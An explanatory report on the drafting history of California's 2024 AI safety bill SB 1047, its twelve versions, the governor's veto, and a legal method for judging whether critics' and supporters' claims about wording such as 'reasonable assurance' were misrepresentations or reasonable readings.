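# Misrepresentation and reasonable reading in the dispute over the wording of California's SB 1047

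## What was SB 1047, and how did its wording change during 2024?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies training the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill was aimed at catastrophes. It covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons used to cause mass casualties, as well as cyberattacks on infrastructure and crimes by a barely supervised model if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

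Much of the public argument concerned what the bill said, and opponents and supporters accused each other of misstating it. The bill had generated "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception", according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on 18 June. Judging the accusations is hard because the wording kept changing. *Bill Texts* (2024), a page on the legislative tracking site LegiScan, lists twelve versions between February and September. A statement about SB 1047 that was accurate in April could be wrong by July, so a fair check has to compare it with the version that was current when the statement was made.

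### Who backed it and who fought it

The bill's sponsors, which in Sacramento means organisations that promote a bill from outside the legislature, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern signed on as coauthors. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the two most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also supported the bill.

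Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Trade associations wrote much of the opposition. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce sent letters that the committee analysts quoted at length, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote separately. This opposition did little to slow the bill in the Senate, its first house, which approved it 32–1 in May.

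### What it asked of developers

The final text of the bill is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as enrolled on 3 September. Its duties applied to the developer of a "covered model", a model large enough to fall under the bill.

Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which critics called the kill switch. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable one of the listed catastrophes, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat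 the procedure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

Other duties continued throughout the model's life. A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance every year, and from 2026 an outside auditor had to examine the developer annually. The developer had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them, and to publish its protocol and audit reports, with redactions. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

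Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

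Most of this was already in the bill that Wiener introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The February text included the protocol, the testing, the shutdown capability, the yearly certification and the 72-hour deadline. Unlike the later text, it exempted developers from most of the duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities in their models. It also provided for a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive the paperwork. Over the following seven months, the legislature kept the duties largely the same but changed the terms that governed them, mainly which models counted, how sure a developer had to be, and how far its responsibility extended to copies of the model.

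### FLOPs, fine-tuning and open weights

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication. Training a model takes an enormous number of them, so the total is a measure of how much computing power went into it. The bill's threshold of 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion operations. The smallest computing cluster that met the bill's definition had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Running nonstop at that speed, it would need about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold.

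The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, gives Wiener's case for regulating models by the number of operations used to train them. He argued that average performance rises predictably with training compute, though performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models then had used about 10^25 FLOPs and, he argued, showed warning signs but were not yet dangerous, so a developer using ten times as much compute, 10^26 FLOPs, ought to test first. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26 for its reporting requirements, while the European Union set a comparable threshold at 10^25.

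Fine-tuning is the further training of a trained model on new data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and it can be very cheap. Assembly committee staff put the original training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using leaked figures that they warned might be unreliable. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour starts to shift after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, changing GPT-4's behaviour would take about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training.

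An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, fine-tune it or strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Most people in the SB 1047 debate called these models "open source". Publication lets independent researchers examine a model and people with bad intentions alter it, which is why rules about shutdown and responsibility for modified copies especially worried open-weight developers.

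### The twelve versions

| Date (2024) | Status | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | Covers models above 10^26 FLOPs or with similar benchmark performance; creates the Frontier Model Division |
| 20 March | Amended | Rewords the benchmark test; protects developers who make and report good-faith errors |
| 8 April | Amended | Deletes a stray "in 2024" from the main compute test; adopts a new definition of AI |
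| 16 April | Amended | Renames the way out of most duties the "limited duty exemption" and makes the assessment for it optional |
| 30 April | Amended | Leaves the covered-model tests as they were |
| 16 May | Amended | Leaves the covered-model tests as they were; last version before the Senate vote |
| 5 June | Amended | Adds the $100 million floor; removes the benchmark test; asks for "reasonable assurance" that a model lacks hazardous capabilities |
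| 20 June | Amended | Removes the limited duty exemption; replaces "hazardous capability" with "critical harm"; allows new compute thresholds from 2027 |
| 3 July | Amended | Keeps 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million; follows review by the Assembly Judiciary Committee |
| 19 August | Amended | Replaces reasonable assurance with reasonable care; abolishes the Frontier Model Division; drops the perjury penalty |
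| 22 August | Amended | Final amendments; both houses then vote on this wording |
| 3 September | Enrolled | Official copy of the bill as passed |

Some of the spring changes corrected mistakes. The February text counted operations "in 2024", which, read literally, might have limited the main test to models trained that year. The Judiciary Committee's staff explained that the phrase had survived earlier editing by mistake, and the California Legislature's text of 8 April no longer had it there. The change of 16 April was more substantial. Until then, the bill required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. The California Legislature's revised summary of the bill replaced "require" with "authorize".

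Like opponents, the Judiciary Committee's staff found the early drafting unclear, although they generally defended the bill's approach. They called the language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague" and noted that the word "reasonable" appeared in many of the definitions and standards. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

The two largest rewrites came in June and August. On 20 June the Assembly privacy committee's amendments put every developer of a covered model under the same duties, with no exemptions. The August changes, by contrast, mostly loosened the bill. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as responses to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. Besides the changes in the table, they limited civil penalties against developers to violations that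 caused harm or an imminent risk of it. They also removed a rule on uniform pricing and specified that fine-tuning a covered model for less than $10 million created no duties.

### Which models the bill covered

The definition of a covered model decided who had to worry about SB 1047 at all, and it went through three distinct forms.

The February version of the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models). It also covered models that fell short on one particular benchmark but had similar general capability. The March amendments replaced the two alternatives to the 10^26 threshold with one. Under it, a model was covered if it was trained with enough computing power to match or beat a model trained with 10^26 operations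 in 2024.

The definition was meant to keep the law from becoming outdated as training became more efficient, but it also meant that the threshold would fall over time. If researchers later learned to reach the 2024 standard with a tenth of the computing power, a training run of 10^25 operations would have brought a developer under the bill, whatever it cost. The Chamber of Commerce coalition complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The Judiciary Committee's staff partly agreed, asking who would decide which benchmarks counted.

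This definition contained no dollar figure, but supporters cited one. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that the bill applied only to developers of the most capital-intensive models, "today costing in excess of $100 million", and Encode Justice wrote that models of this scope would cost at least that much. These may well have been sound estimates of the market in early 2024, but nothing in the bill's text at the time limited it to models that expensive. Someone who read it in April and concluded that it would eventually cover much cheaper models could point to the benchmark clause.

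On 5 June the California Legislature's amended text turned the estimate into a rule. It removed the benchmark test and covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that some supporters of AI regulation complained that this weakened the bill and shortened its useful life.

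They had a point, because the threshold would now tend to rise. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, so the two tests coincide. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million and is no longer covered, and a developer has to exceed 2 × 10^26 operations before any duty applies. From June onwards, the warning about cheap new models no longer matched the bill's text.

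Amendments on 20 June produced the third form, which let the Frontier Model Division reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Assembly staff said the threshold might need to fall if better data and design made a 10^25 model dangerous, or rise if 10^26 models proved harmless and burdened the regulator with unnecessary filings. Only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the same two thresholds in the 3 July version. In August the power to reset the compute threshold passed to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency issued no regulation by 2027, the 10^26 threshold would stay in force.

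### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified. But he objected to the bill's basic design. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and thought this bill was not.

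In the message, he did not cite unclear wording among his reasons or object to the standard of care, the shutdown rule or responsibility for modified models.

The Chamber of Commerce coalition had been making both kinds of objection for months. In April it argued that equating size with risk made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because small models could be more dangerous than large ones. In June it objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Newsom made much the same two arguments in his veto message. The coalition's letters also called the requirements vague and technically infeasible, but Newsom did not repeat that charge. He may have had other reasons for the veto, so the omission does not prove that the dispute over wording had no influence on him, but the veto cannot accurately be cited as a finding that the bill was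 badly drafted.

Wiener answered that the governor had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and he called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He added that he would have welcomed the criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

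## How can a misrepresentation be told from a reasonable reading?

Both sides of the SB 1047 dispute said the plain words of the bill supported them. On 1 July 2024 Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and called some of its public statements about the bill misleading. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that Wiener himself had made legal claims "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill. They cannot both have been right on every point, but neither was necessarily lying, because people honestly misread statutes and read unclear ones in ways the author never intended.

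Accuracy and honesty therefore need separate checks, and accuracy has to come first. The test has four steps:

1. Find the text in print on the day of the claim.
2. State the claim exactly as the speaker made it, and separate what it asserts about the text from what it predicts.
3. Ask whether the ordinary meaning of the words, read with the rest of the bill, supports the claim.
4. Only if it does not, ask what the speaker knew.

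A claim that passes the third step is a defensible reading, whatever the speaker's motives. A claim that fails is unsupported, but it is a misrepresentation only if there is evidence that the speaker knew it was unsupported or did not care whether it was.

People who challenged the bill's critics often treated the last two steps as one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, said the idea that the bill directly applied to startups was potentially the "most widespread misrepresentation" of it. A few lines later, it attributed the statements to "a misunderstanding". These are different accusations, and the commentary gives no evidence of what the speakers knew that would show which is correct.

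### The right version and the exact claim

Andreessen Horowitz objected in its August letter that company officers would have to sign a safety certification under penalty of perjury. The version then in print did require that, but the legislature removed the perjury penalty seventeen days later. The objection was therefore out of date by September, but anyone who checks the letter against the enrolled bill will wrongly conclude that it was false when written.

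For a few days in June, two texts of the bill were in circulation. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill "as proposed to be amended" for the 18 June hearing, and attached the proposed wording. The 5 June version remained the official text until the amendments were printed on 20 June. A statement from that week may be right about one text and wrong about the other, so it helps to look for signs of which one the speaker had read.

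Exact wording matters as much as dates. Critics wrote that developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" the safety of their models. The June text did require an annual certificate, but of compliance with the bill's requirements, not of model safety, so the three verbs should be judged separately.

### Text, application and economic effect

Some claims about a bill concern what the text says, such as whether it contains a perjury clause. Others concern how the Attorney General or a court would apply it, or how it would affect the economy. Andreessen Horowitz's letter made all of these kinds of claims in its headings. "SB 1047 creates new civil liability" is largely a claim about the text, and a reader can begin to check it in the enforcement provisions. "SB 1047 will hurt California's economy" is a forecast. The heading on criminal penalties, which the firm said would deter innovation,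 combined a claim about the text with a forecast of how developers would behave.

Supporters also mixed claims about the bill's text with judgements and forecasts. The Assembly committee's staff promised to "set the record straight" and then wrote that the requirements "are not onerous" and that the bill would not create exorbitant costs for startups training large models. The first claim is a judgement and the second is a forecast, so nobody can establish whether either is right by reading the bill.

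The veto made it harder to tell a misrepresentation from a reasonable reading, because no court ever interpreted SB 1047, no Attorney General enforced it and no developer paid to comply with it. Readers can still check claims about the bill's text against its surviving versions. They can assess claims about its application or economic effect only by whether the reasoning was sound and started from a correct account of the text.

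The law of misrepresentation draws a similar line. Under section 1710 of California's Civil Code, deceit includes asserting as fact something untrue that the speaker does not believe or has no reasonable ground for believing. Predictions usually don't qualify, because there is not yet a fact to misstate. But a speaker who offers a prediction or other opinion he does not hold misstates a fact about his own mind. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case about a company's stated belief that its contracts were lawful, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. It can still mislead if it leads a reasonable listener to assume something untrue that the speaker does not correct, such as that he consulted a lawyer.

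That case concerned an opinion about law, as do most of the arguments over SB 1047. Courts have traditionally treated a statement that a statute exists, or contains a particular penalty, as one of fact. A statement that certain conduct would violate the statute is normally an opinion about legal consequences. The claim that the bill required a certificate under penalty of perjury could therefore be checked against its text, while the claim that a prosecutor would use the clause against founders who made honest mistakes was a prediction. Brookings responded to worries of that kind by pointing out that perjury requires a wilful falsehood, and that prosecutors seldom charge it and win even less often. This is good evidence that the prediction was unlikely to come true, but it does not make the prediction a false statement about the text.

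A forecast can still rest on a false premise. Suppose someone wrote that startups would leave California because SB 1047 forced them to get a licence to train models. No one knows whether startups would have left, but the bill did not create a licensing system, so the stated reason is false.

This report uses these legal rules only to sort statements. A plaintiff in a deceit case must also show reliance and loss, and a lawsuit over lobbying claims would almost certainly fail because the Constitution protects political speech. The Civil Code also covers people who believed what they said but had no reasonable ground for it. Under the narrower four-step test, an honest but careless critic of SB 1047 made an unsupported claim rather than a misrepresentation.

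### How California courts read an unclear statute

The third step needs a method of reading, and Andreessen Horowitz summarised the one courts use in its letter, citing the California Supreme Court's decision in *Hoechst Celanese* (2001). Courts look to the ordinary meaning of the words and, if that does not settle the matter, to context, the purpose of the statute and its legislative history. In practice the order is less strict, since courts read a phrase together with the provisions around it from the start. Purpose and history matter most when the words, read in context, still allow more than one answer. The history includes committee analyses and earlier versions of the bill.

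*How Clear is “Clear”?*, a Virginia Law Review article, traces the idea to an 1805 opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote that plain words leave nothing to construe, but that in cases of ambiguity the mind "seizes every thing from which aid can be derived". How a reader interprets a text therefore depends heavily on whether they find it clear to begin with.

A provision is usually considered ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation. The legal lexicographer Bryan Garner, in *Ambiguity in Law*, warns that disagreement alone does not establish this. A clause in SB 1047 is therefore not ambiguous merely because Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz read it differently. Whoever defends the second reading has to point to the words that support it.

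Context narrows one phrase in the bill's definition of critical harm. The California Legislature listed specific catastrophes and then added "other grave harms to public safety and security", but limited these to harms of comparable severity to those on the list, which begin at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Without that limit, the phrase might cover a large fraud or a serious data breach. A claim that the bill covered a $5 million fraud would fail the third step.

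Judges would reach this result partly through a canon, a standard rule for interpreting a statute from its structure. Under this canon, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those listed. Legal scholars disagree about which canons judges should follow. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, contrast following the canons that lawmakers have in mind with following those that guide an ordinary person's understanding. They tested the second approach by giving 4,500 people in the United States, and a sample of law students, hypothetical scenarios matched to each canon. The ordinary person's understanding is clearly relevant to the public dispute over SB 1047, because most of the people arguing about the bill were not in the legislature. But it is not always enough, because a phrase such as "reasonable care" has a settled legal meaning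 that a competent reader would be expected to look up.

### The instruction to construe the act liberally

In section 7 of the 5 June text, the California Legislature directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The sentence was already in *SB 1047* as introduced on 7 February, and it appears word for word in the enrolled bill, still as section 7.

Instructions to read a law liberally are common in California, whose Civil Code contains one for the whole code. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $450 million of damage would fall below the act's $500 million floor for such attacks, but the Attorney General could argue that it is a grave harm "of comparable severity". A developer would reply that this reading makes the floor pointless. A court told to read the act liberally would have some reason to side with the Attorney General, although the developer's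 argument is strong and might still win.

The $5 million fraud is different because no reasonable reading of the bill covers it, so a court could not use the instruction in section 7 to include it. In *Meyer v. Sprint Spectrum* (2009), the California Supreme Court refused to stretch a consumer protection law with a similar clause beyond what its language could reasonably support. Critics of SB 1047 could therefore cite section 7 in favour of a broad reading that the bill's words allowed, but neither side could use it to add words to the bill. Supporters who said no court would adopt such a broad reading were too confident.

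The clause could also support narrower duties. The legislature named weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as the dangers in its opening findings, but it also said the state should ensure that academic researchers and startups, as well as large companies, had access to computing power. A startup could have cited that purpose to argue against a reading that shut it out of the field.

### Why the author's intention does not settle the meaning

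Supporters could seemingly answer unwelcome readings simply by asking the bill's author, Senator Wiener, who had negotiated the wording and explained in public what he meant. If interpretation aims to find out what the legislature wanted, he seems to be the best source.

California courts would not treat Wiener as an authority on what SB 1047 meant just because he wrote it. In *California Teachers Association v. San Diego Community College District* (1981), the state supreme court declined to rely on a legislator's account of what he had meant by a bill he wrote, because nothing guaranteed that those who voted for it shared his view. Courts can consider an author's statement if it recounts the discussions that led to an amendment, but not if it only gives a personal opinion. In practice, too, a developer deciding in 2027 whether to release a model would have had to go by the statute, and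 a later Attorney General would not have been bound by Wiener's letters. His promises to fix the wording had no legal effect until the amendments were in print.

Committee analyses are better evidence of a bill's meaning, since members can read them before they vote, but they can be as unclear as the bill itself. In the opening pages of the 18 June analysis, the staff wrote that the shutdown duty covered only models that developers "themselves control". In their itemised summary of the same bill, they applied that limit to copies and modified versions but listed "a covered model" without it. A court would have found support there for either side.

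Wiener's explanations matter more at the fourth step. Once he had written to Andreessen Horowitz, the firm could not claim to be unaware of his narrower readings, though it was still entitled to argue that the bill's wording did not support them.

### When a law is too vague to enforce

Opponents also argued that the bill was unclear enough to be challenged as unconstitutional. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids or demands, and it must be precise enough to keep officials from enforcing it however they like. Courts can strike down a law that fails either test.

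Andreessen Horowitz complained that "reasonable assurance" had no clear meaning and cited three cases in support. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal criminal law on firearms, so the case offers little guidance on civil duties. The other two are more relevant because they show that a vagueness challenge can succeed even when nobody faces prison. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the regulator had not given fair notice that brief expletives and nudity could count. In *Butcher v. Knudsen* (2022), a federal appeals court found a Montana registration rule for political committees too vague because its exception for minimal activity was unclear.

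But both of those cases touched on speech, where courts demand more precision than they do in ordinary business regulation. In the leading case on business regulation, *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local licensing rule for shops selling drug paraphernalia. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the law in advance and may be able to ask for clarification, and that civil penalties are less severe than criminal ones. Judgements of degree are also common throughout the law. Under negligence law, for example, people must estimate what a jury will later call reasonable, and the law is not generally considered void for that reason.

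A vagueness challenge to SB 1047's main duties would probably have failed, because those duties were civil and the final version listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. These included the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The challenge would have had a better chance before August, while the certificate still carried a perjury penalty, or if a court had accepted that publishing model weights is a form of speech. The firm wrote that vague laws "may be unconstitutional", which is a defensible legal opinion and a much weaker claim than that SB 1047 was unconstitutional.

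Someone can also call a bill vague in the everyday sense without making a constitutional claim, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff did in April. Where the text is vague in that sense, more readings are defensible, and its drafters have less reason to complain about those they dislike.

### Experiments on biased reading

Each side may have been confident that the text was plain because of what it wanted. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani tested this on law students in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), which also reports their first experiment, *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). In that first experiment, with nearly 1,000 students, those with strong policy preferences about a case were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous. When students were asked instead whether an ordinary reader of English would find it ambiguous, their answers no longer followed their preferences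 in the same way.

The 2011 study tested how readers judge a statute's meaning, rather than whether they find it ambiguous. The researchers gave more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, short accounts of real Supreme Court cases with the disputed statute and each side's reading of it. In one case, the question was whether offering a gun in exchange for cocaine counts as "using" a firearm. The students used a four-point scale to say which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy. They then had to set that preference aside and say which reading was better. Some judged the ordinary meaning for themselves, some judged what the drafters intended, and some judged what ordinary readers would think.

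The clearest result came from a child pornography case that depended on how much of the statute the word "knowingly" applied to. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85 percent thought the government's reading fitted the ordinary meaning better, compared with 11 percent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the question was what ordinary readers would think, the figures were 37 and 40 percent.

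Across all four cases the effect was smaller but consistent. The researchers ran a regression on 1,786 answers, with preferences and readings both scored from 1 to 4. Each one-point move towards the government in a student's preference was associated with a shift of about 0.53 points in the student's own reading of the text. The shift was about 0.48 points when students judged the drafters' intent and 0.21 when they judged how ordinary readers would understand the text. Asking about ordinary readers instead of the student's own reading reduced the association between preference and reading by around three-fifths.

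Asking about the drafters' intent hardly helped, which is a reason to distrust supporters' guesses about what the legislature meant by SB 1047. There is also reason to distrust critics' forecasts of sweeping enforcement, because students' predictions of what a court would decide followed their preferences too.

The students had no legislative history and only short extracts of each statute, and three of the four cases were criminal. In earlier rounds, Farnsworth and colleagues had found no significant difference between students at the start and end of their first year. They suspected that judges have the same weakness but did not test any. There is also no way to check whether the answers about ordinary readers were correct, rather than just less biased. Farnsworth and colleagues recommend the question about ordinary readers as a thought experiment that draws attention to the words' conventional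 meaning.

Support from other researchers is mixed. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2013) reaches the same conclusions, but it is a journal article by the same team, not an independent replication. The Faculty Lounge's *Ambiguity in Legal Interpretation Debate* (2010) lists replies to the first study by Einer Elhauge of Harvard, William Eskridge of Yale and Judge Stephen Williams, but these were essays, not new experiments. In the most important independent test, *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave statutory problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, and the students' answers only modestly less so, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. Kahan's team measured general outlook instead of preferences about the particular case, so the two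 results do not directly conflict, but professional training may well protect readers more than Farnsworth's team supposed.

For SB 1047, the safest inference is that people without legal training, including engineers, founders and campaigners on both sides, could have sincerely found their own reading obvious. Lawyers who wrote for a client or an employer have less of that excuse, although they might be more prone to bias than the lawyers Kahan studied, who had no client to please. The experiments also suggest asking, at the third step, how someone with no stake in AI policy would read the clause.

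### Evidence of what the speaker knew

Sincere people also make unsupported claims, so such a claim is weak evidence of dishonesty on its own, and so is a financial interest. Andreessen Horowitz stood to lose from regulation of its investments, but a stake in the outcome can also bias honest people, and the bill's supporters had commitments of their own.

It would be better evidence if a speaker quoted a clause but left out the words that limited it, or described the bill accurately to the legislature and differently to the public. An internal message admitting that a claim was wrong would be stronger still. Repeating a claim after being corrected can also be evidence, if the correction was specific and the text was clear. A critic who kept citing a provision for weeks after being shown that it had been repealed either knew the claim was false or no longer cared whether it was true. But if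 the correction rested only on the author's word, and the text could fairly be read the critic's way, repeating the claim shows only that the disagreement continued.

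## Did "reasonable assurance" mean that developers had to prove their models safe?

No version of SB 1047 required developers to prove that their models were safe. But the spring wording was stricter than at least one of the bill's defenders later claimed, and the wording that replaced it in June was hard to interpret, so critics had good grounds for calling the standard demanding or unclear.

### How the standard changed

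Until June the bill contained two standards. The stricter one applied to developers that wanted to avoid most of the bill's duties. Such a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to bring about one of the listed catastrophes. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that others might make after training.

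Developers without this exemption had to write a safety protocol. The bill's 16 April text required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be sufficient to prevent critical harm from such a model. A developer could therefore comply without ruling out danger.

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", so the same phrase now applied to both the exemption and the protocol. It also added a one-sentence definition: "Reasonable assurance does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

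| Text in print (2024) | To escape most duties | In the safety protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 4 June | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" that no hazardous capability will arise or that safeguards will suffice |
| 5 to 19 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability and will not come close to one | "Reasonable assurance", as before, but now defined as less than certainty |
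| 20 June to 18 August | No exemption | "Reasonable assurance" that the model will not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| From 19 August | No exemption | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses such a risk |

The June changes altered the requirement's meaning in ordinary English. To exclude a possibility is to rule it out, even if "reasonably" limits how much evidence that takes, whereas assurance comes in degrees. From 20 June the developer also needed assurance about something less absolute, because a model could have dangerous abilities without posing an unreasonable risk.

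### "Prove", "guarantee" and "affirm"

Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the claim in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview that the firm published on 19 June (Midha, 2024). He said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" to cause the harms that the bill listed. He called this an impossible standard and asked how a developer could prove a negative.

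The interview was an edited version of a podcast, *California's Senate Bill 1047*, which Midha and Harris (2024) posted on 6 June, one day after the definition appeared. If they recorded it before 5 June, Midha may have been describing the spring text. That text gives his claim more support, since excluding a possibility is close to showing that something "can't possibly" happen, although he still left out "reasonably". But the 5 June text was current when both the podcast and the interview were published. The written interview also discusses the $100 million threshold, which the legislature added in the same text, so someone who helped prepare the interview knew about the June amendments.

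The 5 June text does not support the claim. Its definition of "reasonable assurance" expressly excluded certainty. The exemption had also been optional since April, so a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could write a protocol and rely on safeguards instead. In everyday speech "prove" can just mean "provide good evidence", and the bill did require developers to gather evidence, but that milder meaning is incompatible with the words "can't possibly".

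The introduction to the same interview instead said that, before training, developers would need to "certify" that their models would not provide hazardous capabilities, and would also need to implement safeguards. "Certify" is closer to the bill's text, because a developer claiming the exemption had to submit a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its claim. But filing the certificate was an alternative to most of the safeguards, and developers without the exemption had to adopt the safeguards but never had to certify that their models lacked hazardous capabilities.

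The word "guarantee" comes from R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a letter to the legislature signed by organisations and individuals. The signatories wrote that the exemption would force developers to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" in a range of harmful ways. A copy from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) is dated June, and the letter mentions both the exemption and the $100 million threshold, which appeared together in print only from 5 to 19 June.

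The exemption was optional, so it required nothing of developers that declined it. The text also allowed for honest mistakes, which a guarantee would not. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still counted as complying with the exemption rules if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. The signatories could fairly have objected that developers would struggle to give even reasonable assurance before training, when there was no finished model to test. By using the word "guarantee", they made a stronger claim than the text supported.

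Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted the bill selectively. It said that anyone developing a covered model must "affirm" that the model "does not have a hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one. In the 5 June text, those words came immediately after a requirement to "provide reasonable assurance", which the Chamber left out. Readers would think developers had to state this as fact, when the bill required only a level of confidence in it. The omission may have been careless summarising rather than bad faith.

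The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) kept using old wording to describe the bill. On 3 April, CalChamber (2024) reported that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training. This was the exemption's original name, and the description was nearly right. The bill then required developers to determine whether they could make one, but allowed them to train under the other duties if they could not. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) described the bill in almost the same words, although the term had been removed from the text almost four months earlier and the exemption itself seven weeks earlier.

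Some people who corrected these claims made mistakes too. *Lies and deception*, an article Lovely co-wrote, accused Andreessen Horowitz of falsehood over the word "prove" and correctly pointed out that the definition was in print at the time. But it also said that the bill "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. For its first four months, the bill required developers seeking the exemption to meet the stricter-sounding test.

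### "Every possible use"

According to Brookings, a "common refrain" among critics was that developers would have to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that "every possible use" of a model would not cause catastrophic harm. Brookings's description combines phrases from several people. "Every possible use" matches wording in an article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who was making a different point.

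In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says...* (2024), a Fortune commentary from 6 August, Li objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model. She wrote that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not "predict every possible use of their model". She did not mention reasonable assurance or say that anyone had to prove anything.

Li was right that nobody can predict every use of a model, but this counts against SB 1047 only if the bill made developers liable for failing to do so, and the July text did not. The AI researcher Gary Marcus made this objection in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, writing that the bill focused on specific critical harms and asked only for "reasonable safeguards" against them. He believed Li had argued in good faith and asked her to reconsider.

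Marcus's reply does not answer a narrower version of Li's worry. The bill limited the harms that a developer had to consider, but people might cause those harms through an open-ended range of uses. A developer checking whether its model could help someone attack a power grid would have to think about prompts, tools and modifications that it had never planned for. It would not need a complete list, but it would need to search widely enough to be reasonably confident. Li could have defended that claim from the bill's text. In its August article, CalChamber went further than Li, asserting that developers would be liable for "failing to foresee and block any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm. This omits both the limit to catastrophic harms and the word "reasonable".

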